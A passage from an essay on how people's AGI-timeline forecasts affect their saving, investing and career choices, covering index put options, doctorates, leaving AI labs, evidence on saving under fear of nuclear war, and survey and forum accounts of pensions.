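| Index halves; life is otherwise normal | 100% | 1 | 5.3% | 42% |
| Index halves; the buyer's wages fall sharply | 90% | 2 | 2.9% | 26% |
| Index falls 38%; the buyer's wages fall sharply | 90% | 2 | 7.4% | 53% |
| Index halves just before humans lose control | 30% | 1 | 18% | 86% |
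| Index halves after AI has made the buyer rich | 90% | 0.1 | 59% | Over 99% |

Giving the money away could make the fourth row more favorable, because a donation to Somalia can do good within weeks. Giving would also help in the fifth row, since other people might still be poor.

### Which beliefs justify buying puts

Cowen is right about people who expect a slow, visible deterioration, provided it includes at least one sharp fall. Suppose someone sees a 5% chance each year that AI causes mass unemployment and halves the market, as in the second row. Their $5,000 of puts would do as much good on average as $8,500 spent today. They also don't need to know when the crash will come. If it came in the eighth year, they would have spent $40,000 on puts and would collect $94,300, while a short seller might have gone bankrupt long before then.

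He is wrong about people who expect a boom followed by a sudden loss of control. They can be almost certain of catastrophe and still have good reason not to buy puts. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% over ten years, but thinks only one catastrophe in ten would follow a crash that left time to use the money. They also see a 1% chance each year that the market halves for ordinary reasons. Their $5,000 of puts would return only about $1,230 on average. Even if they put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, the average return would be only $1,790.

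Cowen suggests that people who buy puts out of their savings lose nothing if the world ends suddenly, because they will have consumed no less before they died. That is true only if they would otherwise have saved the money, rather than spent it on, say, a trip. If life goes on as normal, they lose part of their pension. Spending $5,000 to $10,000 a year on puts would use a quarter to a half of what the $60,000 worker described earlier normally saves. Someone who only wants to protect $50,000 in an index fund could do it for about $530.

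People unsure which kind of future to expect might prefer to wait for warning signs before buying, but by then other investors will have seen the signs too. If volatility rose to 45% while the index was still at $100, the same one-year put would cost about $3.80. To break even, the chance of the market halving while life stayed otherwise normal would have to be 19% a year, up from 5.3%.

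## Changing career or education because of a forecast

Most young workers' future wages are worth far more than anything they could invest, and training can raise those wages. But training costs several years of pay at the start and repays it slowly, so an early AGI could cut off most of the benefit.

### A doctorate or a job now

Suppose a graduate can take a job at $90,000 a year, or spend five years on a doctorate with a $40,000 stipend and then earn $130,000. The table shows what each path pays before AGI ends all wages, with future pay discounted at 3% a year. The salaries are invented and rise with inflation.

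| AGI arrives in | Job now | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $255,000 | $113,000 |
| 10 years | $768,000 | $697,000 |
| 30 years | $1,764,000 | $2,136,000 |

The doctorate pays off if wages last more than about 12 and a half years, so someone certain that AGI will come in ten would earn more by taking the job, but few people can be that certain. The two paths are worth the same to a graduate who expects AGI in three years with 39% probability, in ten years with 39%, and in 30 years with 22%. A person who thinks AGI will probably arrive within a decade could therefore start a doctorate for the money alone. If each dollar would be worth twice as much to them when AGI ends their wages early, the probability of the 30-year date would need to be 36%.

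Whether a doctorate is financially worthwhile also depends on how much of it the student has completed. A student who is two years in and expects AGI in another eight years gains about $26,000 by finishing, even though the doctorate wasn't worth starting on that forecast. A student with one year left gains by finishing if wages last a little over two more years.

This example counts only pay before tax, and in many subjects a doctorate doesn't raise pay by anywhere near 44%. It leaves out how much a person likes or dislikes research. A foreign student whose right to live in the country depends on the doctorate might also have to leave if they quit. The example also omits influence over how AGI turns out, which is the main reason some people with short timelines choose their work.

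### Leaving university early

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in the university's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, each year in college is "one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy five or six, according to Landymore's article *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, published shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025.

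Jurković's argument is stronger for students who have just started than for those who have nearly finished. A student two years from a degree might be able to earn $45,000 a year without it and $70,000 with it, and pay $10,000 a year in fees. Finishing would cost $110,000 in fees and lost wages and raise later pay by $25,000 a year, so the student would have to keep earning until about 6.4 years from now for the degree to pay for itself. On his dates, wages would end slightly too soon. With one year left, the student would have to keep earning until only 3.2 years from now, so finishing would pay off.

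Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she left because she was worried that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. She took a job as a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and had no plans to go back.

Fear of extinction is a weaker reason to leave university than it may seem, because extinction would make savings from a job as useless as an investment in a degree. A student who enjoys university might as well stay. Blair's choice makes more sense as a way to help prevent extinction. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was almost certainly further off. If he is right, Blair has given up an MIT degree for an early start in a field she wanted to work in.

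### Training for AI safety work

People who want to make AGI safer disagree about whether to do a doctorate. Research they finish after AGI arrives may be no use, which seems to count against long training. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, gives reasons against doing one for people who choose careers for their impact, but grants that it suits some of them. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas. The field is short of research leads with those skills, and the post argues that independent research and engineering jobs are much worse preparation for the role.

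The disagreement is partly about how much more productive the training makes someone. If a researcher produces nothing useful during a five-year doctorate but is three times as productively afterward, their total output overtakes what it would have been without the doctorate seven and a half years after they start. If they become only one and a half times as productive, it takes 15 years. Training can be the better choice even if it wouldn't help in every possible future, but early research can also be worth more because others have time to build on it.

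### Joining an AI lab for the money

A job at an AI lab can look ideal to someone who expects wages to end soon, because it pays a lot early on and includes shares that may rise in value if AGI arrives. Some students leave doctorates for this kind of job. Huxiu's *模型一代* (2026), a Chinese article about AI's effect on universities, describes one who quit an American doctorate in 2026 to join a large Silicon Valley company for more than $1 million a year. He felt he had done badly because people around him were earning several times as much. One doctoral student in AI said the dropout rate among people they knew had risen from 30% to almost 50%.

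These departures are weak evidence that the students expect AGI soon. A student offered $1 million a year would give up about $3 million in pay by spending three more years on a doctorate, which few degrees could make up for even if AGI never came. The companies also have better equipment, and Huxiu reports that their interns can use about 80 graphics cards, compared with eight in a university laboratory.

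The main objection to these jobs is that the work may hasten the outcome the employee fears. Someone who joins only for the pay also has to stay long enough to receive the shares.

### Leaving an AI lab

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose changing medians appeared earlier, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and its exit documents said that people who refused could lose their vested shares. He refused, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said was roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after press reports in May 2024, and he kept the shares.

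Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" in a statement reproduced by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He had decided to leave the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026).

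Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares vest only after six (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He therefore gave up all his Anthropic shares about ten weeks before the company's IPO, though nobody has published what they would have been worth. He still owns shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

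Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which measures AI capabilities, about two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton writes that people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, and that humanity may not survive this. Benton thinks politicians won't restrain AI companies as long as outsiders can't see what the companies are building, and wants to show that independent checks are possible.

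In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the AI race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He rejects the companies' claim that they must build powerful AI before a less responsible rival does. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He asks lab staff to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may endanger humanity.

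Bengio accepts that there are good reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that insiders have. He also has a stake in whether they stay, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that needs researchers and is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero that month.

Whether leaving an AI company helps depends largely on who would take the job next. If the replacement would do 80% as much good, a safety researcher who stays adds only the other 20%, and could probably do more in an outside job that would otherwise go unfilled. But Benton reports that safety staff fear less conscientious people would replace them, and if they are right, leaving could make the company more dangerous. A researcher who mainly makes models more capable has less reason to worry about this, because a weaker replacement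 would slow the company down.

### Choosing work that AI might not take

AGI as defined here does intellectual work, so jobs that need manual work or personal contact might last longer. Fortune (2026) describes a student, Timperman, who switched her major to marketing that spring and kept analytics as a minor. She wanted to build relationships and think critically, which she said AI can't replace. That choice is risky for someone who expects AGI, since much of marketing is desk work and AGI would by definition be able to think critically.

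Moving into a manual trade is more consistent with expecting AGI soon. In *Safe Haven or Dead End?*, Haslberger and Bajka (2025) surveyed more than 11,500 people in seven European countries and found that those who felt most at risk from technology saw vocational training as a safe haven.

People who expect AGI to end their jobs may still do better to wait before switching careers. An accountant earning $80,000 a year could train as an electrician for three years at $40,000 a year and then earn $65,000. If AGI ends accounting wages in five years and robots end electricians' wages in 15, the accountant would earn $900,000 over the 15 years by switching now, but $975,000 by working until the accounting job disappears and then retraining, ignoring interest. If both jobs last 30 years, switching now would cost the accountant $525,000 compared with staying in accounting.

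Waiting to retrain as an electrician works only if an accountant can still get a training place later. Thousands of other accountants may want one in the same year, and if the delay lasts more than about 14 months without pay, switching early would have been better. The newcomers could also push down electricians' wages.

### Earning quickly while wages last

Some people would rather work longer hours in their current job and save the extra pay before AI can replace them. This makes sense only if the savings are likely to be valuable afterward. The earlier odds were 40% ordinary, 40% survival and 20% catastrophe. If people who survive have a one-in-five chance of receiving neither wages nor a public income, an extra saved dollar does about 76% as much good as it would if the ordinary future were certain. Even with a risk aversion (g) of 3, it does about 96% as much. Under these assumptions,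 people who wouldn't work overtime to save for retirement in an ordinary world have no reason to do so because of AI.

Under log utility, workers have more reason to work overtime than in an ordinary world once the chance of having no income after surviving AGI passes about 36%. A worker with no savings might reasonably put the chance that high, particularly in a country with no AI industry to tax.

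Beliefs about AGI can also affect when people take time off. Someone who expects AGI to leave them with plenty of money and free time could work now and postpone a planned year of travel, but someone who fears catastrophe has reason to travel first.

### How many people change course

Newspapers report on people who quit school or a job because they expect AGI soon, which makes quitting look more common than it is. If 1,000 students at a university expect AGI within ten years, ten drop out, and journalists interview three of them, readers hear about those three and none of the 990 who stayed. Dropouts who found interesting jobs are probably also easier to find and more willing to talk than those who ended up unemployed.

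Resignations can attract a lot of attention, whereas staff rarely announce that they are staying. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios. Benton writes that many former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the systems they are building. One of them, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. People with similar fears can therefore make opposite choices, and we can't infer from the number of resignations how many people are afraid.

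Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also count people who haven't changed anything. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16% of about 3,800 American students surveyed in October 2025 had already changed their field of study because of AI. Among students taking bachelor's degrees, 13% had changed, and 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing. The students came from an opt-in online panel, so they may not be typical.

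Ten percent of workers had changed the industry they were aiming for because of AI, and another 13% had considered it, according to a survey for the third quarter of 2026 by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026). The survey counts 20% of workers as considering a trade or manual job, but this includes 13% who only thought about it sometimes, 4% who were actively considering or planning it, and 3% who were in the process of switching. Technology, media and telecommunications was about as common a destination as health, education and social work among those who had changed or considered changing industries, which suggests that some people respond to AI by moving toward it and others by moving away.

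A study of 18,000 workers in 16 countries found that 30% feared losing their job to technology, including over half of those in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (University of Oxford, *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*). Workers with this fear were more likely to say they intended to train outside work, and the link was strongest among people who felt in control of their own lives (Innocenti and Golin, 2022, *Human capital investment and perceived automation risks*). The study did not measure whether workers went on to retrain.

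People who intend to retrain may not do much training. *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?* (Jansen, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies found the employees most at risk from automation were the least likely to take part in work-related learning. Some may want to retrain but lack time, money or their employer's support.

None of these surveys asked people when they expected AGI, and expecting it soon could instead discourage retraining. Workers who think a machine will take their current job have good reason to learn another, but they have much less reason to spend years retraining if they think AI will soon do nearly every job.

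### Which changes can be reversed

Postponing training is fairly easy to reverse. For the graduate in the first example, taking the job for three years before starting the doctorate costs about $78,000 if AGI takes 30 years, but gains about $141,000 if AGI arrives after three. That favors waiting, though living on a stipend may be harder at 30 with a child and a mortgage than at 23.

Students who take a formal leave of absence can usually return, while those who withdraw may have to reapply and could lose a scholarship. An accountant who becomes an electrician can return to accounting, but their knowledge will be out of date and their license may have lapsed. People who leave an AI lab can often find another well-paid job, unless they have publicly criticized the industry and no longer want to work in it.

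Shares are harder to recover. Coxon can no longer get the shares he would have received by staying two more months, and Kokotajlo kept his only because OpenAI changed its policy. If someone joins a lab for the money and later regrets it, giving the money away won't undo the work they did to speed up AI.

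## Whether fear for the future has changed saving before

According to the saving formula, people should save less if they fear dying before they can spend the money, and more if they fear losing their wages. They should also save less if they expect abundance to reach them whatever they do. Economists have looked for the first two effects among ordinary people, during the Cold War and more recently in surveys about AI. There is very little evidence on the third.

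### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

A nuclear war would have been much like the catastrophe future, because it would have killed savers and their heirs and destroyed much of their property. In 1963, 89% of Americans polled put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50-50 or worse, and in a December 1981 poll, 76% thought war was likely within a few years.

The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war had reduced American saving. To test this in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), he needed a measure of the threat for every year from 1948 to 1979. No pollster had asked the same question for that long, so he used the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. The *Bulletin*'s board moves the hands toward midnight when it thinks the danger of nuclear war has grown. The hands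 stood at two minutes to midnight in the late 1950s and at twelve in the mid-1960s. Slemrod then estimated how well the clock predicted the share of income that households and companies saved, after allowing for income, wealth and unemployment.

Saving was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the clock stood at two minutes to midnight than when it stood at twelve minutes. Saving averaged 10.2% of income over the whole period, so the difference was about a sixth of the average. Slemrod found a much larger effect with an index that combined the clock with the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. With the arsenal at its 1979 size, a move from nine minutes to four would have lowered saving by 3.9 points.

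Slemrod used a two-period model much like the one behind the saving formula to check whether people might reasonably react this strongly. The table shows how far saving should fall, in percentage points of income, if people come to think nuclear war within about 30 years is more likely. As before, g is risk aversion.

| Increase in the chance of nuclear war | g = 1 (log utility) | g = 2 | g = 5 |
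|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 6.2 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 points | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 points | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The estimate of 1.7 points is well within this range, but something other than fear could have caused the fall. Although Slemrod had 32 years of data, the clock changed only eight times, so he was in effect comparing nine periods that differed in many other ways. None of his equations included inflation, for example, which was high for much of the 1970s. Two series that both drift slowly can also look related by chance.

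The clock stood much closer to midnight in the 1950s than in the 1970s, so it doesn't explain on its own why Americans saved no more in the later decade. Adding the Soviet arsenal to the index helps explain this, but the arsenal grew enormously between the two decades, so the index would also pick up anything else that had lowered saving by the 1970s. A version that averaged the clock over five years lost its statistical significance when Slemrod added more controls. He didn't consider the evidence conclusive.

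Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, later added a series of polls on whether Americans expected nuclear war, which reflect savers' own beliefs more closely than the clock does. They found that these expectations significantly lowered saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

### Frightened countries and frightened people

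Slemrod's next study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988), compared the average saving rates of 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1981 to 1984. Gallup had asked people in each country to rate from 0 to 10 the chance of a world war within ten years. In the United States, 54.5% thought the chance was at least even, the highest share of any country, and net private saving was 9.6% of income. In Japan, the share was 38% and the saving rate was twice the US rate.

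Slemrod found that if the share of people who thought world war likely was ten percentage points higher, a country saved 4.1 percentage points less of its income. This estimate allows for income growth, the population's age, public pensions and how many older men still worked.

That is too large to believe. If only the extra 10% of people changed their behavior, each would have to cut saving by 41 percentage points of income. The average country in the study saved about 15%, so they would have to stop saving and borrow heavily every year. By the saving formula, even someone who went from no fear of war to expecting a 25% chance of dying in one should cut saving by only about 18%, assuming log utility and 20 years of retirement after 40 of work. If a tenth of the population did that, national saving would fall by about 0.3 points. In a country with more worried people, everyone else is probably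 more afraid too, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The estimate also depends on giving large countries more weight. When Slemrod counted all 20 equally, it fell to about 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Swedes were among the least worried people in the sample but saved about as little as Americans. The result held when he left out the United States. Still, 20 countries are very few for separating the effect of fear from five other influences on saving, let alone from national differences he didn't measure, such as how easily people can borrow. Slemrod notes that Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey earlier found no consistent link between saving and fear of war across several advanced countries.

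We can learn more by comparing individuals, because they share the same banks, taxes and public pensions. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. The Cold War was ending by then, and the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years had dropped from 52% in late 1983 to 29% in 1989. People who still feared nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings than drawing on them. Greater fear also went with less favorable changes in saving and lower planned saving. These results held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

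This is the best evidence from the nuclear era, because it links each person's fear to that person's saving. It still doesn't prove that the fear came first. Someone who is bad at planning ahead might save little and then use the end of the world as an excuse. People in financial trouble may also be gloomy about everything, including world politics. The controls account for these possibilities only if the surveys measured the right traits.

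### Misjudging one's own chance of dying

People can also fear an early death without expecting everyone else to die with them. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. When they put these beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, the young saved 26% less and retirees spent their savings 27% more slowly than people who knew the true odds. With these beliefs, the model fitted data on actual spending 88% better.

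The beliefs came from an online survey of almost 5,000 Americans aged 28 to 78, who used a slider to give their chance of living another one, two, five or ten years. In Heimer and colleagues' example, a 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of surviving five years but thinks it is 92.8%, as if he faced an extra risk of death of about 1.4% a year. Someone who believed there was a 13% chance of human extinction over the next ten years would see about the same extra risk, so the man's pessimism is much closer in size to many people's fears about AI than ordinary health worries usually are.

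The 26% figure comes from a model, so it doesn't show that a 13% chance of extinction makes young people save 26% less. The result depends heavily on how economists build the model. In an earlier version of the paper, the young reached retirement with only 10% less. The survey did find that people with badly mistaken survival beliefs were more likely to save nothing, and this link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. But as with the findings on nuclear war, the correlation can't establish that the belief caused the behavior.

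Some of the apparent pessimism may also come from careless use of the slider. A person whose true chance of survival is 99.4% can guess much too low but can't guess more than 0.6 points too high, so random errors pull the average down. Women aged 28 in the survey expected to live to 84 on average, only two years less than the official projection. They are unlikely to have also planned for an extra 1.4% risk of death every year until retirement.

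Heimer and colleagues also gave half the people in the survey the correct survival odds for someone of about their age and sex. This made little difference to what they said about their own chances.

### American workers who fear losing their jobs to AI

Fear of losing one's wages should lead to precautionary saving, but the most direct test for AI so far found the reverse.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions about AI to a national survey of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. It counted workers as worried if they rated their agreement that they might lose their job to AI at least 4 out of 5. The worried share rose from 5% to just over 10%, according to *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026). But 60% of workers expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry.

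Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, found that the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than those who didn't, after adjusting for differences such as income, age, industry and whether they had cut their saving the year before.

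Worry about AI can explain very little of the rise from 11% to 21% in the share of workers expecting lower saving. If another 5% of workers became worried and each became 8 percentage points more likely to expect lower saving, that share would rise by only 0.4 points. Most of the rise happened among workers who weren't worried about AI, who were 10 points more likely to expect lower saving in 2025 than similar workers a year earlier.

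Higher prices are a more likely reason than fear of AI for workers to expect to save less. In 2025, about 41% of workers said they couldn't afford everything they had bought the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a smaller share of their income, compared with 11% of other workers. Those who both feared AI and could afford less were the most likely to expect a cut. Suppose someone earns $60,000 and saves $6,000 a year, and then their rent and food cost $4,000 more. However much they fear for their job, they can save only $2,000 unless they cut other spending. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that many worried workers may already have been in financial trouble or seen it coming.

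Some of the workers may still have been saving as the textbook predicts. People who expect to lose their job in June will try to save until then and live on their savings afterward, so they will probably save a smaller share of their income over the year. The survey also asked whether the share would fall, not how much people were saving, so it counts a cut from 30% to 25% the same as a cut from 5% to nothing. And the brief defines saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who stopped adding to a bank account and bought AI shares as insurance might have reported saving less.

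Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely to expect lower saving than younger workers without the worry. This is surprising, since an older worker has less time to rebuild savings after losing a job. But the sample contained only 116 worried workers of any age across both years, which makes this result and others for smaller groups very uncertain.

### Pension contributions in Luxembourg

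*Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, reports signs of precautionary saving in Luxembourg. Workers who thought AI and other advanced technology threatened their jobs put more into voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from people in kinds of work that are usually less secure.

The study used instrumental variables, a method for telling cause from correlation. Researchers look for an outside influence that makes workers feel more threatened but doesn't otherwise affect their saving. If workers exposed to it also save more, the fear is probably the reason. The method fails if the influence affects saving in another way, such as by changing pay.

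The Luxembourg and Boston results don't necessarily conflict. The Luxembourg study measured how much workers put into pensions, while the Boston result comes from a question about their overall saving in the year ahead. A worker could move $2,000 from a bank account into a pension without saving any more in total. Pensions are also a poor way to prepare for unemployment next year. The Luxembourg workers may have been more afraid of a poor retirement than of a sudden layoff, or they may have had enough money left over to act on their fears.

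### Telling people that AI will come soon

All these studies observe people who were already afraid. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang instead tried to change what people expected. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, with each group given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth was given no date.

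UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about job losses or more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Reading a forecast did raise concern about unemployment when Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups. But when the groups were analyzed separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang think people may have found that forecast more believable than the others.

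The experiment didn't measure saving. It also can't show how people with short timelines behave, because participants who read that AI would arrive in 2026 barely changed their estimates of when jobs would disappear. It does suggest that a headline about AGI in 2030 probably won't make many people stop paying into their pensions. Personal experience may be more persuasive. In the Boston surveys, the share of workers with doctorates who feared losing their job to AI rose from zero to 14% in a year, during which many of them had probably watched AI get better at their work.

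### What convinced believers do

The clearest evidence about people who are sure of a catastrophe comes from a study of people who believed a religious prophecy. The Christian broadcaster Harold Camping announced that the world as people knew it would end on 21 May 2011, and he spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction. In the weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted end (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

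Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the $5, even to $500. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't set a date, made choices similar to those of people in ordinary experiments. The choices were private, so Camping's followers weren't choosing the $5 to impress one another. Raising the chance that they would actually be paid didn't change their choices. Some followers told the researchers that they were also making larger decisions because of the prophecy, and newspapers reported that believers were emptying their bank accounts.

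Choosing $5 now over $500 in four weeks makes sense only for someone who sees less than about a 1% chance that the later money will be any use. Hardly any AGI forecast implies a chance that low. Someone who gives even odds that money will become useless to them within ten years, with the same risk every week, should prefer any sum above about $5.03 in four weeks to $5 now. In this experiment, they would look just like the Adventists. Camping's followers show that people will act on a belief in the end of the world if they are certain of both the event and its date, but most people with short timelines are certain of neither.

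### Which findings apply to people with short timelines

Fear of an AI catastrophe probably lowers saving. Russett and Slemrod's surveys and the work on mortality beliefs both link fear of death to lower saving, and Camping's followers are an extreme case. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, and the large country-level estimates don't help. For someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, the saving formula suggests a fairly small cut, which an observer could easily miss in one person's accounts or mistake for the effect of a rent increase.

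The Boston findings on lost wages probably apply much less well. An engineer at an AI company who expects AGI by 2030 can usually still afford to save, and higher-income workers in the survey were less likely to expect a cut. Ordinary precautionary saving is a better guess for people like this, though the Luxembourg result offers only limited support because it came mainly from workers in less secure jobs. A freelance illustrator with short timelines might behave more like the worried workers in Boston, because they have no money left to save.

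None of these studies measured how people save when they expect AI to make everyone rich. The closest evidence is that workers in the Boston survey who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely to expect their saving rate to fall. If they expected higher pay, consumption smoothing would predict that they save less now and spend some of that future income early. But becoming more productive at work is very different from everyone becoming rich, and some of these workers may have expected a raise within the year that would make saving easier.

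Someone with short timelines can have all three expectations at once, which makes averages misleading. Suppose ten people with equal incomes all expect AGI by 2032. Four fear extinction and save 20% less, four fear losing their wages and save 20% more, and two change nothing. On average they save as much as they would have without the forecast, even though eight of them changed how much they save because of it.

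## What people with short timelines have done with their money

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked AI researchers, forecasters, LessWrong readers or effective altruists both when they expect AGI and what they save, owe and own. Such a survey could show how an AGI forecast affects people's finances. Share sales by staff at AI companies are fairly well documented, but the records don't include the sellers' AGI forecasts. Personal accounts online often give both a forecast and a financial decision, but they come from a few people who chose to write them.

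### What a survey would have to detect

The closest evidence is an informal poll of effective altruists, in which the median respondent expected AGI in 2035 and about a quarter thought it wrong to invest in AI. But that is an opinion about what people should do, and someone who disapproves of buying Nvidia shares may still own them through an index fund. In Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, 6% of about 200 newsletter readers said they would rely on AI instead of worrying about retirement, but these readers chose to reply and weren't selected for having short timelines.

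Even a good survey could easily miss the modest cuts in saving that the formula implies. For a 20% chance of catastrophe, the saving rate calculated earlier was 86% of normal, so a person who normally saves 15% of their income would save about 13%. If saving rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a survey would need about 900 people with short timelines and 900 similar people without them to have an 80% chance of detecting this two-point difference. A far smaller survey could show that people with short timelines had stopped saving altogether.

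### Minimum pensions

In summer 2022, Tobes, a LessWrong user, met an alignment researcher at a party in London. The researcher said nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it.

The title of Tobes's post, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, overstates the story. When British employers enroll their staff in a pension, the minimum contribution is usually 8% of a band of earnings, including at least 3% from the employer. If the researcher meant this minimum, his colleagues were still saving for retirement, much like the 35-year-old in the earlier example, who contributes only enough to get the full employer match.

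The story is weak evidence even about that one workplace. Tobes relied on a memory that the post calls "so so". The researcher also may not have known what his colleagues saved elsewhere, such as in ISAs, which they could withdraw money from long before they could access a pension.

Not everyone who works on AI risk has short timelines. At an AI governance event in June 2023, Tobes asked guests to place notes on a chart of AGI dates and the chance of catastrophe. Most put AGI around 20 years away, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. The second-largest group saw about a 75% chance that everyone would be killed in around seven years. If all the guests had disclosed their pensions, the average would mainly have reflected the people who expected AGI in around 20 years.

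In replies to the post, one person reported putting money into a pension, and another was still saving for retirement in various ways. An Australian regretted every contribution to their pension. They had just seen Google's Gemini 1.5 model and, less importantly, OpenAI's video generator Sora. They said their median date for AGI had barely moved, but they now thought it less likely to take a very long time.

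Focusing on that part of the forecast is sensible, because someone who thinks AGI will make savings useless needs a pension only if AGI comes late. But a week of product news is weak evidence for ruling out late dates. The regret also mattered little in practice, since Australian employers have to pay into super whatever their staff believe about AI.

Pension contributions can be a poor guide to how much someone saves in total or how long a career they are planning for. One LessWrong user put perhaps 7% of their income into retirement savings, mainly to collect the subsidies, and significantly more into other investments. Another contributed the maximum because they expected the tax savings to outweigh the 10% penalty for early withdrawal.

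Soares has gone further than the others and hasn't paid into his 401(k) for about ten years. If he had contributed $6,000 a year and earned 3% above inflation, the account would now hold about $69,000 more. Someone with a good salary could replace that within a few years if they turned out to be wrong about timelines. After another 20 years without contributions, the gap would be about $285,000.

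Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also doubts that he will need retirement savings. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reports that he expects everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if people are still around. Unlike Soares's reason, this one could hold without extinction, provided the owners of the machines share what the machines produce. We can't infer from either man's view on retirement accounts what he saves outside them.

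### Spending a little more and keeping a reserve

A LessWrong thread from around 2022, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, has more detailed accounts. The largest change in saving came from a programmer who had been an "early-retirement fanatic", giving up a great deal of comfort to save as much as possible. With timelines of five to ten years, they now spent more. But they had also taken time off during the pandemic and found they didn't enjoy not working. That alone would be a good reason to stop saving for early retirement, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to AI.

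Shorter timelines had made another contributor consider dropping their plan to retire early, but they kept it because they would feel anxious without a nest egg. They had become "a little bit more liberal" with money for fun and were planning a trip to Thailand, though they said timelines had influenced this only somewhat. They had also decided against a mouth guard for teeth grinding, because it would be uncomfortable now and the benefit might come too late.

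A young doctor in India thought human extinction was probable and expected to be dead before 50, but was still careful with money. The doctor thought AGI would either fix everything or kill everyone, and that savings would hardly matter in either case. They were saving in case the transition was slower and AI put people out of work for years before anything improved. They also hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years, because they doubted India could afford a basic income.

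Others had made smaller adjustments or none. Someone in their twenties worried less about retirement savings. One person kept a broad index fund for the unlikely case that AI goes well, governments pay little or no basic income, shares still earn returns and money stays useful. Another, who saw a decent chance of dying within ten years, was giving more to charity and investing in AI companies. One thought everyone would soon die and saw no point in retirement planning.

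One contributor suggested saving normally until strong signs appeared that AGI was five to ten years away, then switching from long-term saving to spending. When asked what those signs would be, the contributor had no good answer, except that machines still couldn't do the difficult parts of cooking, warehouse work or driving. A plan like this could easily fail, because someone who hasn't chosen the signs beforehand can always wait for clearer ones.

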